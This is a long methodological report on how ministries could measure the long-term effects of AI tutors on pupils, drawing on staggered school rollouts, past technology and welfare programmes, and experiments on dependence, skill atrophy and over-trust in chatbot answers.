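Other pupils in the trials had a human tutor who encouraged them but didn't teach reading. They used the platform for about one more minute a week in one district and four more in the other, and their reading did not measurably improve. Because both groups had access to the platform, the trials don't measure the effect of access. They do show how little pupils can end up using a tool even when their school sets aside time for it. The pupils who used it also tended to be the stronger readers, so a rollout with similar take-up would provide the least evidence on weaker readers, the children of most concern.

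Low take-up shrinks the effect of the offer. If the offer affects pupils only by getting them to use the tutor, researchers can undo the shrinkage:

effect on users = effect of the offer ÷ (share using the tutor in early schools − share using it in late schools)

In the example, no pupils in the late schools have the tutor, so the effect on users is 0.02 ÷ 0.40, or +0.05 SD. This is still an average over pupils who would have done different things without the tutor. Compared with what they did before, a quarter of users lose 0.10 SD and three quarters gain 0.10 SD. Dividing corrects for pupils who ignored the tutor but not for chatbot use. In Head Start, the offer raised attendance by about two thirds in the first year, and the same division gave an effect of about 0.25 SD for children who attended because of the offer.

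The division increases the margin of error by the same factor as the effect. If the effect of the offer has a margin of 0.03 SD either way, which would be good for a national study, the effect on users has a margin of 0.075 SD when 40 percent take up the tutor. At 10 percent, the margin is 0.30 SD, about as large as the biggest gains in the short trials, so the study could rule out very little.

Researchers also have to decide who counts as a user. Suppose 40 percent of pupils in the early schools log in at least once, but only 10 percent use the tutor every week. Dividing an average gain of 0.02 SD across all pupils by 0.10 gives a gain of 0.20 SD for weekly users, but this assumes that the tutor had no effect on the other 30 percent. If it did, the 0.20 wrongly includes their gains or losses. Counting everyone who ever logged in is safer, but it gives a less interesting average for a very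 mixed group.

The method fails when offering the tutor changes something besides pupils' use of it. Winning a Head Start lottery does nothing for a child who stays at home, so Kline and Walters had good reason to think that the offer affected children only through attendance. But Estonia gave teachers premium AI accounts and training months before their pupils got the app, and a better-prepared teacher can help a pupil who never opens it.

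Suppose the training raises every pupil's score by 0.03 SD, 20 percent of pupils use the tutor, and the tutor lowers each user's score by 0.10 SD. The effect of the offer is 0.03 − 0.02, or +0.01 SD. Dividing by the take-up of 0.20 gives an apparent gain of 0.05 SD for pupils whom the tutor harmed. This error grows as take-up falls, because the effect of the training is divided by a smaller share of pupils. In such a programme, the effect of the offer is still a valid estimate of what the whole package did, and it would be better to report that figure and leave out the effect on users.

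### Word problems and graphs

Since there may be no schools without chatbots, Rismanchian and colleagues looked for the effect of chatbots in the records of ALEKS, the American mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students have to do directly on the screen.

If students began handing their work to chatbots after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to the time they spent on graph problems. A weaker year group or a website redesign would probably have affected both kinds of problem.

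The records cover 3.2 million attempts at problems between 2015 and 2025. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time high-school students spent on word problems fell by 31 percent relative to graph problems. It fell by 27 percent among college students and 9 percent among middle-school students, with no detectable change in grade 5.

Students might have just become faster at word problems, so the researchers looked at a placement test on the same platform, which colleges use to decide which mathematics course a new student can take. The time spent on word problems fell by about 12 percent relative to graph problems among students who took the test at home, but didn't change among those who took it under supervision. This difference is hard to explain unless the students at home were getting help.

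The test also showed what students had learned. The software normally chose questions to suit each student, which could have distorted the result, so Rismanchian and colleagues used only questions that it inserted at random. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. A question that 60 percent of students used to get right would now be answered correctly by about 53 percent. In unsupervised tests, which students took at home, the odds rose by 85 percent, which would raise the same 60 percent to about 74 percent. A college that looked only at the unsupervised tests would have concluded that students were improving.

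The Star mentions a similar pattern in a study of 27,000 Chinese students, in which AI use cut homework time and raised homework scores but led to significantly worse exam results.

The finding about learning is much less certain than the one about time. It comes from 6,698 answers to 66 questions, and the odds of a correct answer could plausibly have fallen by anywhere from 2 to 44 percent. For the question that 60 percent of students used to get right, that is a loss of between half a percentage point and 14 points. Rismanchian and colleagues never observed anyone using AI. They also measured study time and test results in different groups of students, so they can't show that the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later got the questions wrong. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

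Students may also have scored lower under supervision because they have become worse at reading. Word problems require more reading than graph problems. The OECD reports that reading scores fell steeply in its latest results, and that the share of 15-year-olds' reading that was quick but inaccurate nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9 percent. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI could lower scores under supervision while raising them at home, but poorer reading could have caused the fall and cheating the rise. They found no sign of a decline on word problems before ChatGPT, which counts against poorer reading as an explanation, although they had only about two years of test data from that period.

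The method may also not work for long, because it needs problems that AI can't easily do. Chatbots now accept images, and AI agents can operate a web browser, so students may soon use AI for the graph problems too. The gap between the two kinds of problem would then shrink even if students were learning less of both.

The grade 5 result may be the most useful one for a ministry planning a rollout. Ten-year-olds seem to have changed their study habits much less than older pupils, at least on this platform and up to 2025, so a comparison with children who use little AI may remain possible longest in primary schools. But in the Estonian survey, two thirds of pupils in grades 3 to 9 had used generative AI in the past month, which suggests that the comparison won't remain possible for many years.

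## Whether early and late schools stay different long enough

Even a good comparison between schools with and without the tutor ends when the last schools join, and a president who has promised a tutor to every child won't want to wait long for that. But pupils who graduate three months before their school joins never get the tutor from the programme, so researchers can still compare them with graduates of the early schools when they are all 40.

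### Pupils who leave before the tutor arrives

In the imaginary country from earlier, early schools get the tutor in September 2026 and late schools in September 2028. Suppose these are secondary schools, where pupils start at about 12 and leave six years later. The table shows how many school years each entering class spends with the tutor.

| Started secondary school in September | Left in summer | Years with the tutor, early schools | Years with the tutor, late schools | Difference |
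|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 2027 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2022 | 2028 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2023 | 2029 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2024 | 2030 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2025 | 2031 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2026 | 2032 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2027 | 2033 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 2028 | 2034 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Pupils who started at a late school in 2021 or 2022 left without ever having the tutor. Those who started at an early school in the same years had it for one or two years, at about 16 to 18. Most pupils that age learned to add fractions long ago, so comparing the two groups might reveal dependence or atrophy but can't show much about whether using a tutor keeps younger children from acquiring such skills. The late-school pupils could also use a chatbot at home or an AI tutor at university, so they are unexposed only to the programme's tutor.

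In each class that started between 2023 and 2026, pupils at early schools get two more years with the tutor than pupils at late schools, however long they use it in total. In the 2026 class, pupils at early schools start using it at 12 and pupils at late schools at 14. That is a good test of whether starting younger matters, but comparing six years of use with none would require the late schools to wait six years.

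Researchers could estimate the effect of a gap longer than two years by adding comparisons together. Suppose every two years of use lowers a pupil's end-of-school score by 6 points.

1. In the class that started in 2022, early pupils had two years of use and late pupils none. The gap is -6, which is the effect of two years.
2. In the class that started in 2024, early pupils had four years and late pupils two. The gap is -6 again. Adding the effect of two years gives -12 for four years.
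3. In the class that started in 2026, early pupils had six years and late pupils four. Adding this gap of -6 to the -12 gives -18 for six years, or 0.18 SD.

The late pupils in the second step had the tutor in their last two years of school, as the early pupils in the first step did, but from 2028 to 2030 instead of 2026 to 2028. The sum is right only if the tutor had the same effect in both periods, and the third step depends on a similar assumption about four years of use. Developers will almost certainly have replaced the underlying model by then, perhaps several times. The uncertainty also grows with each step. If every gap has a margin of error of 0.03 SD and the errors are independent, the margin for six years is about 0.05 SD.

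Real programmes offer less than this. Estonia's programme reached nearly all upper secondary schools in its first year, so there is hardly any gap between early and late schools. But it began with grades 10 and 11, so the pupils then in grade 12 presumably graduated in 2026 as the last class without it. Comparing them with the class of 2027, who will have had the app for about a year and a half, would mix the programme's effect with the effects of everything else that changed in between. El Salvador's first and last schools will start nearly three years apart, but officials picked the first ones for their advantages.

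### A gap of one term

In a Czech and Slovak trial of a tool meant to encourage curiosity, Bartos and colleagues randomly assigned 62 schools to start in February or March 2026 and another 62 to wait until September, which is a very short gap. The trial covers about 3,600 eighth-graders aged 13 and 14. Teachers in the early schools had to use the tool in class for 15 to 60 minutes a week over three months, or about 3 to 13 hours per pupil. In June, pupils in both groups were due to take tests of mathematics and analytical thinking, and a task that measured how much tedious work they would do to learn the answer to a mystery.

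This design rules out clean long-term estimates, so Bartos and colleagues fall back on the late schools not catching up completely. From September the late schools get the tool without intensive monitoring, and their teachers may no longer be teaching the same pupils. The lottery should therefore leave pupils at early schools with more total hours of use.

Economists call a lottery used in this way an instrument. The calculation is the same division that corrects for low take-up, with hours in place of users:

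effect per hour = difference in later results ÷ difference in hours of use

If pupils at early schools end up with 8 hours of tutor use and pupils at late schools with 3, and the early pupils later score 0.05 SD higher, the estimated effect is 0.01 SD per hour. This estimate assumes that an hour at age 13 has the same effect as an hour at 14, and that the lottery affected pupils' later results only through hours of use. The second assumption is doubtful because the early schools' teachers also had extensive training and close support.

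A difference of 5 hours is also very small. The researchers calculated that the original comparison could reliably detect an effect of 0.14 to 0.18 SD on curiosity, and any effect that remains after the late schools partly catch up will probably be harder to detect. They describe the follow-up as exploratory and hope to use data on which high schools the pupils go on to attend.

*Update to the Pre-Analysis Plan for Harnessing AI to Spark Curiosity* scheduled the final tests for June 2026, and the trial's registry entry lists 31 December 2026 as its end date. Bartos and colleagues do not appear to have published results by early December. Their results will show the effect of a term with the tool, but finding out whether it changed anything by age 18 depends on the fallback.

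### Ten years of laptops in Peru

Peru has the longest-running lottery comparison of a technology in schools, and it lasted partly by luck. From 2009, the government gave a small, cheap laptop to every pupil in rural primary schools selected by lottery. *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2017) compared 318 schools after 15 months. The programme had raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18 but had no effect on achievement or enrolment. The government then gave laptops to that study's comparison schools, which ended its comparison.

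The original lottery covered 956 schools, including the 320 chosen for the first study. *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024) excluded those 320, which were no longer useful for a long-term comparison, and 105 one-teacher schools, which had all received laptops. That left 531 schools, 296 with the programme and 235 without.

Even there the gap narrowed. Comparison schools began to receive some laptops in 2011 and had about 0.4 per pupil by 2019. Cueto and colleagues report that the supply in the laptop schools began to shrink in 2014 as machines broke or went missing. But the comparison schools never had one laptop per pupil, so the researchers could still compare schools with more laptops to schools with fewer.

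Their first set of results comes from the national exam for second-graders, which they followed from 2009 to 2016. They could rule out average gains of more than 0.05 SD. Second-graders have only been at school for two years, so no pupil in these results had used a laptop at school for longer than that. The results can show whether schools got better at using laptops over time, and apparently they didn't, but not what eight years of use does to a child. A ministry that tests the same grade every year after introducing an AI tutor could easily mistake the number of years since the rollout for the number of years each pupil has used the tutor.

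To study longer-term effects, Cueto and colleagues linked second-graders to their later exams and school records. They could match 69 percent to a fourth-grade exam and 48 percent to an eighth-grade one. In the version published in 2025, they report no significant effects on achievement in secondary school, on finishing primary or secondary school, or on university enrolment. They found some evidence of harm, as the share of pupils moving up a grade each year was about 1 percentage point lower in the laptop schools. Pupils with laptops were also about 2 percentage points less likely to finish primary school on time, but that difference was not statistically significant.

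A survey of 140 of the schools in 2013 tested reasoning more directly. Pupils with laptops were better at using them but did no better on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract reasoning in which pupils choose the shape that completes a pattern. Teachers in the laptop schools reported using computers in class for only 0.8 hours a week more than other teachers, who used them for 3.7 hours, which may explain why the laptops had so little effect. As in Tennessee, the long follow-up came after only a small change in what pupils did.

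Cueto and colleagues contrast their result with a study by Lakdawala and colleagues of Peruvian schools that got internet access at different times. Test scores in those schools were 0.02 to 0.03 SD higher after one year and 0.06 to 0.11 SD higher after five. The pupils tested were second-graders both times, so the growth may come from schools learning to use the connection. No lottery set the order, so it could also come from schools that were already improving being connected first. If internet access did cause the growth, a study that stopped after a year would have missed most of the benefit.

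### Computers for everyone, or for the poorest

Uruguay introduced laptops much faster. Its programme, Plan Ceibal, began in 2007 with the aim of giving a laptop to every pupil in public primary and middle schools, and it reached schools in the capital in 2009. For about two years, some regions had laptops and others did not. *The Impact of a One Laptop per Child Program on Learning* (2014) used the exact date on which each pupil received a laptop to compare pupils who had had one for different lengths of time, and found no effect on mathematics or reading scores in the first two years.

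After 2009, no public schools were without laptops, so researchers had to compare people of different ages. Yanguas (2020), in *Technology and Educational Choices*, compared people young enough to have received a laptop at school with slightly older people who were not, about a decade after the programme began. The younger group did not stay in education longer. The gap in schooling between public and private school pupils also persisted, even though the laptops had closed the gap in access to technology. Among those who went to university, however, people who had been in the programme as children were less likely to study science and technology. If that is right, years of laptop use changed a choice that school exams do not measure.

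A country that gives a tutor to every school at once is left with comparing age groups, which is a weak method because people born five years apart also live through different economies, curricula and teachers' strikes. Comparing them with private school pupils helps a little, since those pupils lived through the same years without the programme, but they come from richer families and may have reacted differently to the same events.

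Romania's Euro 200 programme gave low-income families a voucher towards a home computer if their income fell below a cut-off. *Home Computer Use and the Development of Human Capital* (Malamud and Pop-Eleches, 2010) compared families just below the cut-off with the very similar families just above it. Receiving a voucher raised the chance of owning a computer by more than 50 percentage points, according to NBER's *Home Computers and Human Capital*. Children in families that received vouchers got lower school grades, but their computer skills improved and they scored higher on Raven's matrices, the reasoning test that showed no effect in Peru.

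Grades and reasoning test scores therefore moved in opposite directions. One explanation is that children with a computer spent less time on schoolwork but got some practice at solving puzzles. Malamud and Pop-Eleches (2008) surveyed an earlier round of vouchers and found that winners spent less time on homework. They also found that parents' rules about homework and computer use appeared to reduce the effects. A ministry that measured only grades or only reasoning would have missed the other effect.

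A cut-off suits AI tutors because officials like to send help where the need is greatest. A ministry could rank its schools by poverty, give the tutor to those above a threshold, and compare the schools on either side of it. The comparison has no fixed end date, but it lasts only while the ministry keeps the same threshold and the schools below it don't buy a tutor themselves. In Romania, families that missed out could still buy a computer, and the earlier survey came only two years after the vouchers.

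### Sesame Street's uneven signal

The oldest example on this list is *Sesame Street*, a television programme that first aired in the United States in November 1969 to teach letters, numbers and other skills to children below school age. About a third of the population couldn't watch it. Most of the stations carrying it were on UHF channels, whose signals travel less far than those of the older VHF channels, and only 54 percent of households with a television had a set that could receive UHF.

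Regulators had assigned the channels years earlier, so a county's reception did not depend on how much its parents cared about education. Kearney and Levine (2016), in *Early Childhood Education by MOOC*, used the differences in reception to compare people born between 1959 and 1968. Those below school age in 1969 could benefit from the show, while those already at school were mostly too old for it. They used difference-in-differences, with older children in place of scores from before the show and younger children in place of scores from after it.

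In the 1980 census, when these people were between 12 and 21, the younger group was more likely to be in the right grade for their age if they came from a county with good reception. Strong reception, compared with typical weak reception, raised that share by about 3 percentage points. Since 20 percent of the sample had fallen behind, this reduced the number of children behind by about 16 percent. The effect was larger for boys and in poorer areas.

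By adulthood the measured effects were much smaller. Kearney and Levine found no effect on how much education people completed, and small gains in employment and wages. In the final version of their paper, *Early Childhood Education by Television*, they call the long-term estimates "generally imprecise". They point out that falling a grade behind at a young age doesn't predict dropping out of high school very well, so the early gain may have mattered less than it seemed to.

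A different effect seems to have lasted much longer. The show had a racially mixed cast and portrayed working women, which was unusual for children's television at the time. In *Casting roles, casting votes*, Duquennois and Zeng applied the same comparison of counties and ages to surveys taken from 2006 onwards, when the children were between about 40 and 60. In high-coverage counties, the younger group was about 4 percentage points more likely to vote. White respondents showed less racial bias on a test of how quickly people associate Black and white faces with positive words. The study found no effect on education or income. The result on bias is weaker than the one on voting, because anyone could volunteer to take the bias test on a website, whereas the survey organisers checked voting against official records.

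The first official evaluation of *Sesame Street* encouraged a random group of families to watch the show, but so many of the other families watched it anyway that the comparison failed, as Kearney explains in the American Economic Association's *Learning from Sesame Street* (2019). For the second year, the evaluators went to two cities where most poor families couldn't receive the show and gave a random half of their sample cable television or a UHF converter. Kearney and Levine calculate that vocabulary scores rose by 0.36 SD. Studies that encourage some pupils to use an AI tutor face the same problem as the first evaluation.

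Reception improved as families bought newer televisions, so the gap between counties closed. A permanent difference between people remained, because a child who was 3 when the signal was poor and 7 when it improved had missed the show at the age it was made for. Students who graduate before a late school gets the tutor miss it in a weaker sense, because they can still start using AI at 19. Nobody knows whether AI use matters more at some ages than at others.

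### Cash in Mexico and deworming in Kenya

Outside education technology, the two staged programmes with the best-known long follow-ups both had short gaps between the early and late groups. Mexico's Progresa paid poor rural mothers if their children went to school and the family attended health check-ups. A lottery chose 320 villages to start in 1998, and another 186 joined about a year and a half later.

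Two decades later, María Caridad Araujo and Karen Macours tracked down the children from both sets of villages. Among those who had been about to move from primary to secondary school during those eighteen months, children from early villages got more schooling. In their early thirties, they also earned more and were more likely to have moved away. Children from early villages who had been in the womb or very young at the time also ended up with more education.

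Such a short gap probably mattered for twenty years because many village children left school for good after the primary grades. Money that arrived in 1998 could keep a twelve-year-old in school, but if it arrived at the end of 1999, the same child might already have been working for a year. These children belonged to leaving cohorts, like the pupils in the table who graduate before their school gets the tutor.

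Susan Parker and Tom Vogl studied Progresa without using the lottery. They compared areas that the national expansion reached early with those it reached late, and people young enough to benefit with those who were too old. Women who had grown up with the programme had more education and did better in the labour market. Researchers could use the same approach for an AI tutor if the ministry recorded when each school started, although they would again have to assume parallel trends.

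Kenya's deworming programme divided 75 schools into three equal groups, and pupils in the first two groups received about 2.4 more years of treatment on average than pupils in the third. Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer reported in 2004 that the programme had cut absence from school by a quarter but had not raised test scores. The trial became famous, however, for the higher hourly earnings found up to twenty years later. Researchers relying on exams would have concluded that the programme did nothing for learning, and might well have ended the study before the earnings gains appeared.

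Critics have challenged nearly every step of this argument:

- Although people usually describe the assignment as a lottery, the researchers went down a list of schools and put every third one in the same group. That is probably as good as random, but it isn't the same thing.
- Families and teachers knew which schools were getting the pills, and those schools also had health education. Either could have raised attendance.
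- In 2015, Alexander Aiken, Calum Davey and colleagues found errors in the original calculations, mainly affecting the benefits claimed for neighbouring schools. When they analysed each year separately with methods more common in epidemiology, the evidence on attendance was weaker. Miguel, Kremer and Joan Hamory Hicks replied that the corrected data still supported their main conclusions and that splitting the years threw away information.
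- Reviews by Cochrane, which pools medical trials, have found little or no benefit from mass deworming for children's growth or school performance. Supporters answer that most of these trials took place where infections were much lighter than in western Kenya in 1998.

The earnings result is also hard to reconcile with the modest effects on health, and it comes from one trial in one district. The estimate is so uncertain that a much smaller true effect would be unsurprising. The dispute has lasted so long partly because nobody can repeat the trial with the same children. If a tutor rollout produced a surprising result in 2045, researchers would face the same problem unless several countries had run rollouts.

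### Lasting effects and surviving comparisons

| Programme | What separated the groups | What narrowed or ended the gap | Latest follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, laptops | Lottery among schools | Comparison schools got some laptops from 2011 | About 10 years |
| Uruguay, laptops | Delivery date, then age | All public schools had laptops after about two years | About 10 years |
| Romania, vouchers | Family income cut-off | Other families could buy computers | About 2 years |
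| United States, *Sesame Street* | Television signal and age | Better televisions and cable | About 50 years |
| Mexico, cash | Lottery among villages | Late villages joined after 18 months | About 20 years |
| Kenya, deworming | Every third school on a list | Last schools joined in 2001 | About 20 years |

The follow-ups in Mexico and Kenya lasted roughly ten times as long as the gaps between the early and late groups. So even a gap of a year or two can support a comparison for decades if it falls at an age when it changes something permanent, such as whether a child stays in school. But a comparison based on a two-year gap still measures only the effect of two more years of the programme. If AI tutoring does harm only after five years of steady use, only Peru's gap and perhaps the one between *Sesame Street*'s counties, of those in the table, come close to being long enough to show it.

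The earlier technology programmes don't give much reason to expect large lasting effects in either direction. Laptops in Peru and Uruguay had no detectable effect on how much education pupils completed, and the early benefit of *Sesame Street* was mostly no longer detectable by adulthood. The effects that did appear late were often in outcomes that nobody had measured at first, such as voting, choice of degree or wages. But none of these programmes did pupils' homework for them, and a laptop without an internet connection is a poor guide to how a chatbot might affect a child's reasoning.

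The programmes that researchers follow for decades are probably somewhat unrepresentative, because it is easier to raise money to revisit a famous success than a programme that showed no effect after a year. Bouguen and colleagues concentrated their search for long-run evidence on cash transfers and child health. Peru's laptop programme is a useful exception, since researchers went back despite a disappointing first result and found a second disappointing result.

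Peru also shows how large a study needs to be. With 531 schools and a decade of records, Cueto and colleagues could rule out all but small gains in test scores, but they couldn't tell whether laptops delayed 2 in every 100 children. A harm of that size would affect thousands of pupils in a national programme. Detecting it would take a larger lottery, a wait of more than two years before the government starts to close the gap between schools, and school records that researchers can link to the same pupils much later.

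## How to test for dependence, skill atrophy and epistemic effects

Keeping some schools without the tutor for years would achieve little if the pupils then sat only an ordinary exam. If the schools that got the tutor early finished 10 points behind, their pupils might have lost the habit of working alone, forgotten something they once knew, or never learned it, and the exam scores could look the same in all three cases. The exam also wouldn't measure any change in how far pupils trust an AI, because they sit it without one.

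Researchers can detect skill atrophy by comparing pupils' test results with their own earlier ones. To find skills that pupils never acquired, they can compare them with pupils at schools that get the tutors later in the rollout. Detecting dependence takes at least two tests, one when pupils stop using the tutor and another after a few weeks of working alone, because dependent pupils recover in that time. To detect epistemic effects, researchers have to observe how pupils respond to an AI's right and wrong answers.

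### Four groups on the day of the test

In the forty-school country, the late schools get the tutor in September 2028. In the spring before that, the ministry could give every pupil in a grade the same supervised test and draw lots within each school to decide who may use an AI assistant during it. This would produce four groups: pupils in early and late schools, with and without AI during the test. All pupils allowed AI would use the same assistant, which should not be the official tutor because only pupils in the early schools are used to it.

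Suppose late-school pupils average 500 points without AI and 540 with it. The table shows five results that the early schools might get.

| Early schools' result | Without AI | With AI | Gap | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as late schools | 500 | 540 | 40 | The tutor changed neither skill |
| Better with AI only | 500 | 560 | 60 | Pupils use AI better and work alone as well as before |
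| Better both ways | 510 | 570 | 60 | Pupils learned more and also use AI better |
| Worse without AI only | 480 | 540 | 60 | Dependence, atrophy or a skill never acquired |
| Worse both ways | 480 | 520 | 40 | Weaker skills, which AI only partly makes up for |

A wider gap doesn't prove dependence, because a change in either score can widen it. Three of these results have the same 60-point gap, but pupils are worse at working alone in only one of them. In the last row, the gap is a normal 40 points, although pupils working alone score 20 points lower than they would have without the tutor. The difference between early and late schools in the "without AI" column is better evidence of harm.

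Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, separates the same two quantities for people who use AI to check whether claims are true. The "epistemic transfer effect" is the effect of earlier practice with AI on later performance without it. The "tool-removal cost" is the difference between performance with and without the tool at the time of testing. Trattner keeps the term "tool-removal cost" for continuity but warns that it measures neither dependence nor lost skill.

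Assisted scores may be even less informative in a school test, because current AI models can answer nearly every question on it. If pupils mostly copy the AI's answers, they will all score close to the maximum, and the gap between their assisted and unassisted scores will be little more than a constant minus the unassisted score. The assisted half is more useful if the AI sometimes makes mistakes that pupils have to catch.

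A fall from 500 to 480 without AI could still reflect dependence, a lost skill or a skill never learned. To test for dependence, the ministry could have pupils in both groups of schools work without AI for a month and then sit another version of the test. If the early schools catch up, dependence is the most likely explanation. If they remain 20 points behind, the skill is probably missing, and only results from an earlier test can show whether pupils ever had it. The month should involve practice rather than new teaching, because teaching could supply a missing skill and make the gap look like dependence.

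Each pupil should have AI for the whole test or for none of it. If pupils lose the assistant partway through, even a few minutes of use can affect how they work for the rest of the test.

### Ten minutes with AI, then none

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured that effect in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, using three online experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States. Each experiment lasted about a quarter of an hour. In the first, people worked through 15 fraction problems, and just over half of them, chosen at random, had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The assistant already had the solutions, so people could get an answer immediately by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone.

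Participants could skip any problem. Their pay didn't depend on getting answers right and there was no penalty for mistakes, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence. Skipping probably also reflects ability to some extent, since people have more reason to skip a problem they can't do.

| | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading comprehension |
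|---|---|---|---|
| People recruited (analysed) | 354 (305) | 667 (585) | 201 (168) |
| Problems with AI available | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Solved afterwards, AI group against no-AI group | 57% against 74% | 71% against 77% | 76% against 89% |
| Skipped afterwards, AI group against no-AI group | 20% against 11% | 10% against 7% | 8% against 1% |

The differences in problems solved are 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 SD, which are large for such short sessions. But the first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues left out people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with AI could solve three by copying its answers. This removed 26 percent of the no-AI group but only 3 percent of the AI group, so the people left in the no-AI group were probably stronger than those left in the AI group.

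In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a short test before anyone had AI. They also gave the no-AI group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it when the other group lost AI, in case the sudden change was off-putting. The difference in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they mainly asked for answers. Those people solved 65 percent of the final problems, compared with 76 percent for those who asked for hints and 77 percent for the no-AI group. They did about as well as the others on the first test, which makes it less likely that they were weaker to begin with. But participants chose how to use the AI, and people in a hurry might both ask for answers and skip problems.

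These experiments are good evidence that AI can reduce effort and performance immediately after use, as the open chatbot did in the Turkish high school, but they give no evidence on whether the effect lasts until the next morning. The participants were also adults with nothing at stake, whereas pupils in an exam have a reason to keep trying.

Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slower, so that each use of AI makes the next one more tempting. If so, the difference in skipping between early and late schools should grow with years of use. A ministry could check this by including a skip button in its unassisted test every year. It should hold the test at least several days after pupils last used the tutor, so that it doesn't mistake a brief after-effect for a lasting change. A second test on the afternoon of a tutor lesson would measure the after-effect separately.

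### A score from before the tutor

Researchers can distinguish lost skills from slower growth only if students were tested before the rollout. For example, schools that get the tutors early and schools that get them late might both average 500 in 2026. If the early schools reach 520 in 2028 while the late schools reach 540, the early schools have improved, but by less. If the early schools fall to 490, they have lost skills.

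Averages can still hide atrophy, because a pupil who forgets fractions may learn enough geometry to make up for it. Researchers could instead track individual skills, for example by taking all the pupils who added fractions correctly at eleven and counting how many can't do it at thirteen. If the share is 12 percent in schools that get the tutor late and 20 percent in schools that get it early, the tutor probably accounts for 8 percentage points. The other 12 include pupils who guessed correctly the first time or would have forgotten anyway, so a ministry without a comparison group would overestimate the tutor's effect.

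The two tests also need to be equally hard. Trattner points out that when researchers use different questions before and after without checking their difficulty, the change in scores measures neither learning nor loss. One solution is to write two versions and randomly assign which one each pupil takes first.

A ministry that has already started its rollout can't run a baseline test, but it may be able to link pupils to their results in earlier national exams, as researchers did in Peru. Baselines are most useful for older pupils, who have more skills to lose, although even a test from 2026 would come after general chatbots had been available for several years.

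The most suggestive evidence on atrophy so far comes from adults. Trattner cites a study of several colonoscopy centres by Budzyń and colleagues, in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of examinations before their centres introduced AI and 22.4 percent afterwards. The doctors seem to have lost some of a skill they once had, but the study had no comparison group, so a change in patients or workload could also explain the drop.

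The large Chinese study of homework and exams by Strömberg and colleagues followed pupils for 30 months and found longer-run losses on entrance exams too. It compares pupils who took up AI at different times, which makes it one of the existing studies most similar to a national rollout study. But its results depend on the assumptions of that design, and we can't tell from lower exam scores alone whether pupils forgot material or learned less of it.

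### Catching the AI's mistakes

The most direct way to test whether pupils trust an AI too much is to show them wrong answers from it and see whether they notice. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, did this with 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. Each pupil saw eight mathematics puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer, and decided whether to use that answer. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Pupils accepted 52 percent of the wrong answers and rejected 28.5 percent of the right ones.

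About half the pupils had first spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works and where it fails. The others read a much shorter, general introduction.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short introduction | 81% | 56% | 25 points |
| Text on how ChatGPT works and fails | 63% | 49% | 14 points |

In Puppart and Aru's study, pupils who had read the longer text seemed more suspicious of every answer and no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the study had counted only the wrong answers that pupils accepted, the text would have looked mildly helpful. With 36 pupils, the change from 25 to 14 points could easily be chance, but it shows why a test needs to include right answers as well as wrong ones.

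Mistakes are harder to spot in an ordinary conversation. Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) describes a study by Tiffany Li and colleagues in which 177 adults and college students learned statistics with a chatbot that made planned mistakes. Although they had an online textbook, a search engine and a small bonus for reporting errors, they had only about a 15 percent chance of reporting one. Participants who encountered errors got 25 to 30 percent of their practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 percent among those who didn't.

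Some participants checked only when the chatbot contradicted something they already believed, which is little help to a beginner. This also makes schools harder to compare. If pupils at schools that got the tutor early catch fewer errors about fractions, they may trust the AI more or know less about fractions. To tell which, researchers need to know how pupils do on similar questions without AI.

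In the first experiment of *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), 359 people at a university laboratory answered seven puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer. Two thirds of them, chosen at random, could use a chatbot that was secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others. The rest, who had no AI, got 46 percent right. People with the chatbot got 71 percent right when it was correct and 31.5 percent when it was wrong.

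Those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 80 percent of the time. That figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have chosen the tempting wrong answer on their own. The 14-point drop relative to the group without AI is a better measure of the harm.

A national test should also choose at random which of the tutor's answers to make wrong. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a classroom tool that rewrote a chatbot's replies to be fluent but false, without telling the students. It did so only when a second model judged that a student had set up the chatbot poorly, so students who set it up well saw fewer errors. That may suit a lesson on AI mistakes, but it would make comparisons between students misleading.

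Researchers should plant errors only on test day, never in the tutor that pupils use all year, because undetected errors do harm. They should correct the planted errors straight afterwards. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a pupil was foolish to trust the tutor. If the tutor is right 99 times out of 100, accepting its answers is usually sensible, but a pupil who does so will score badly on a test in which half the answers are wrong. Comparing schools that got the tutor early with those that got it late is more informative than the score alone.

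### Confidence, second sources and variety

Researchers can also test whether pupils know when they might be wrong, by asking them to give the probability that each answer is right and comparing those probabilities with the results. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people without AI rated their confidence at 65 out of 100 and got 46 percent right, so they were overconfident by about 20 points. Those with AI rated it at 77 and got roughly 51 percent right, an excess of about 26 points.

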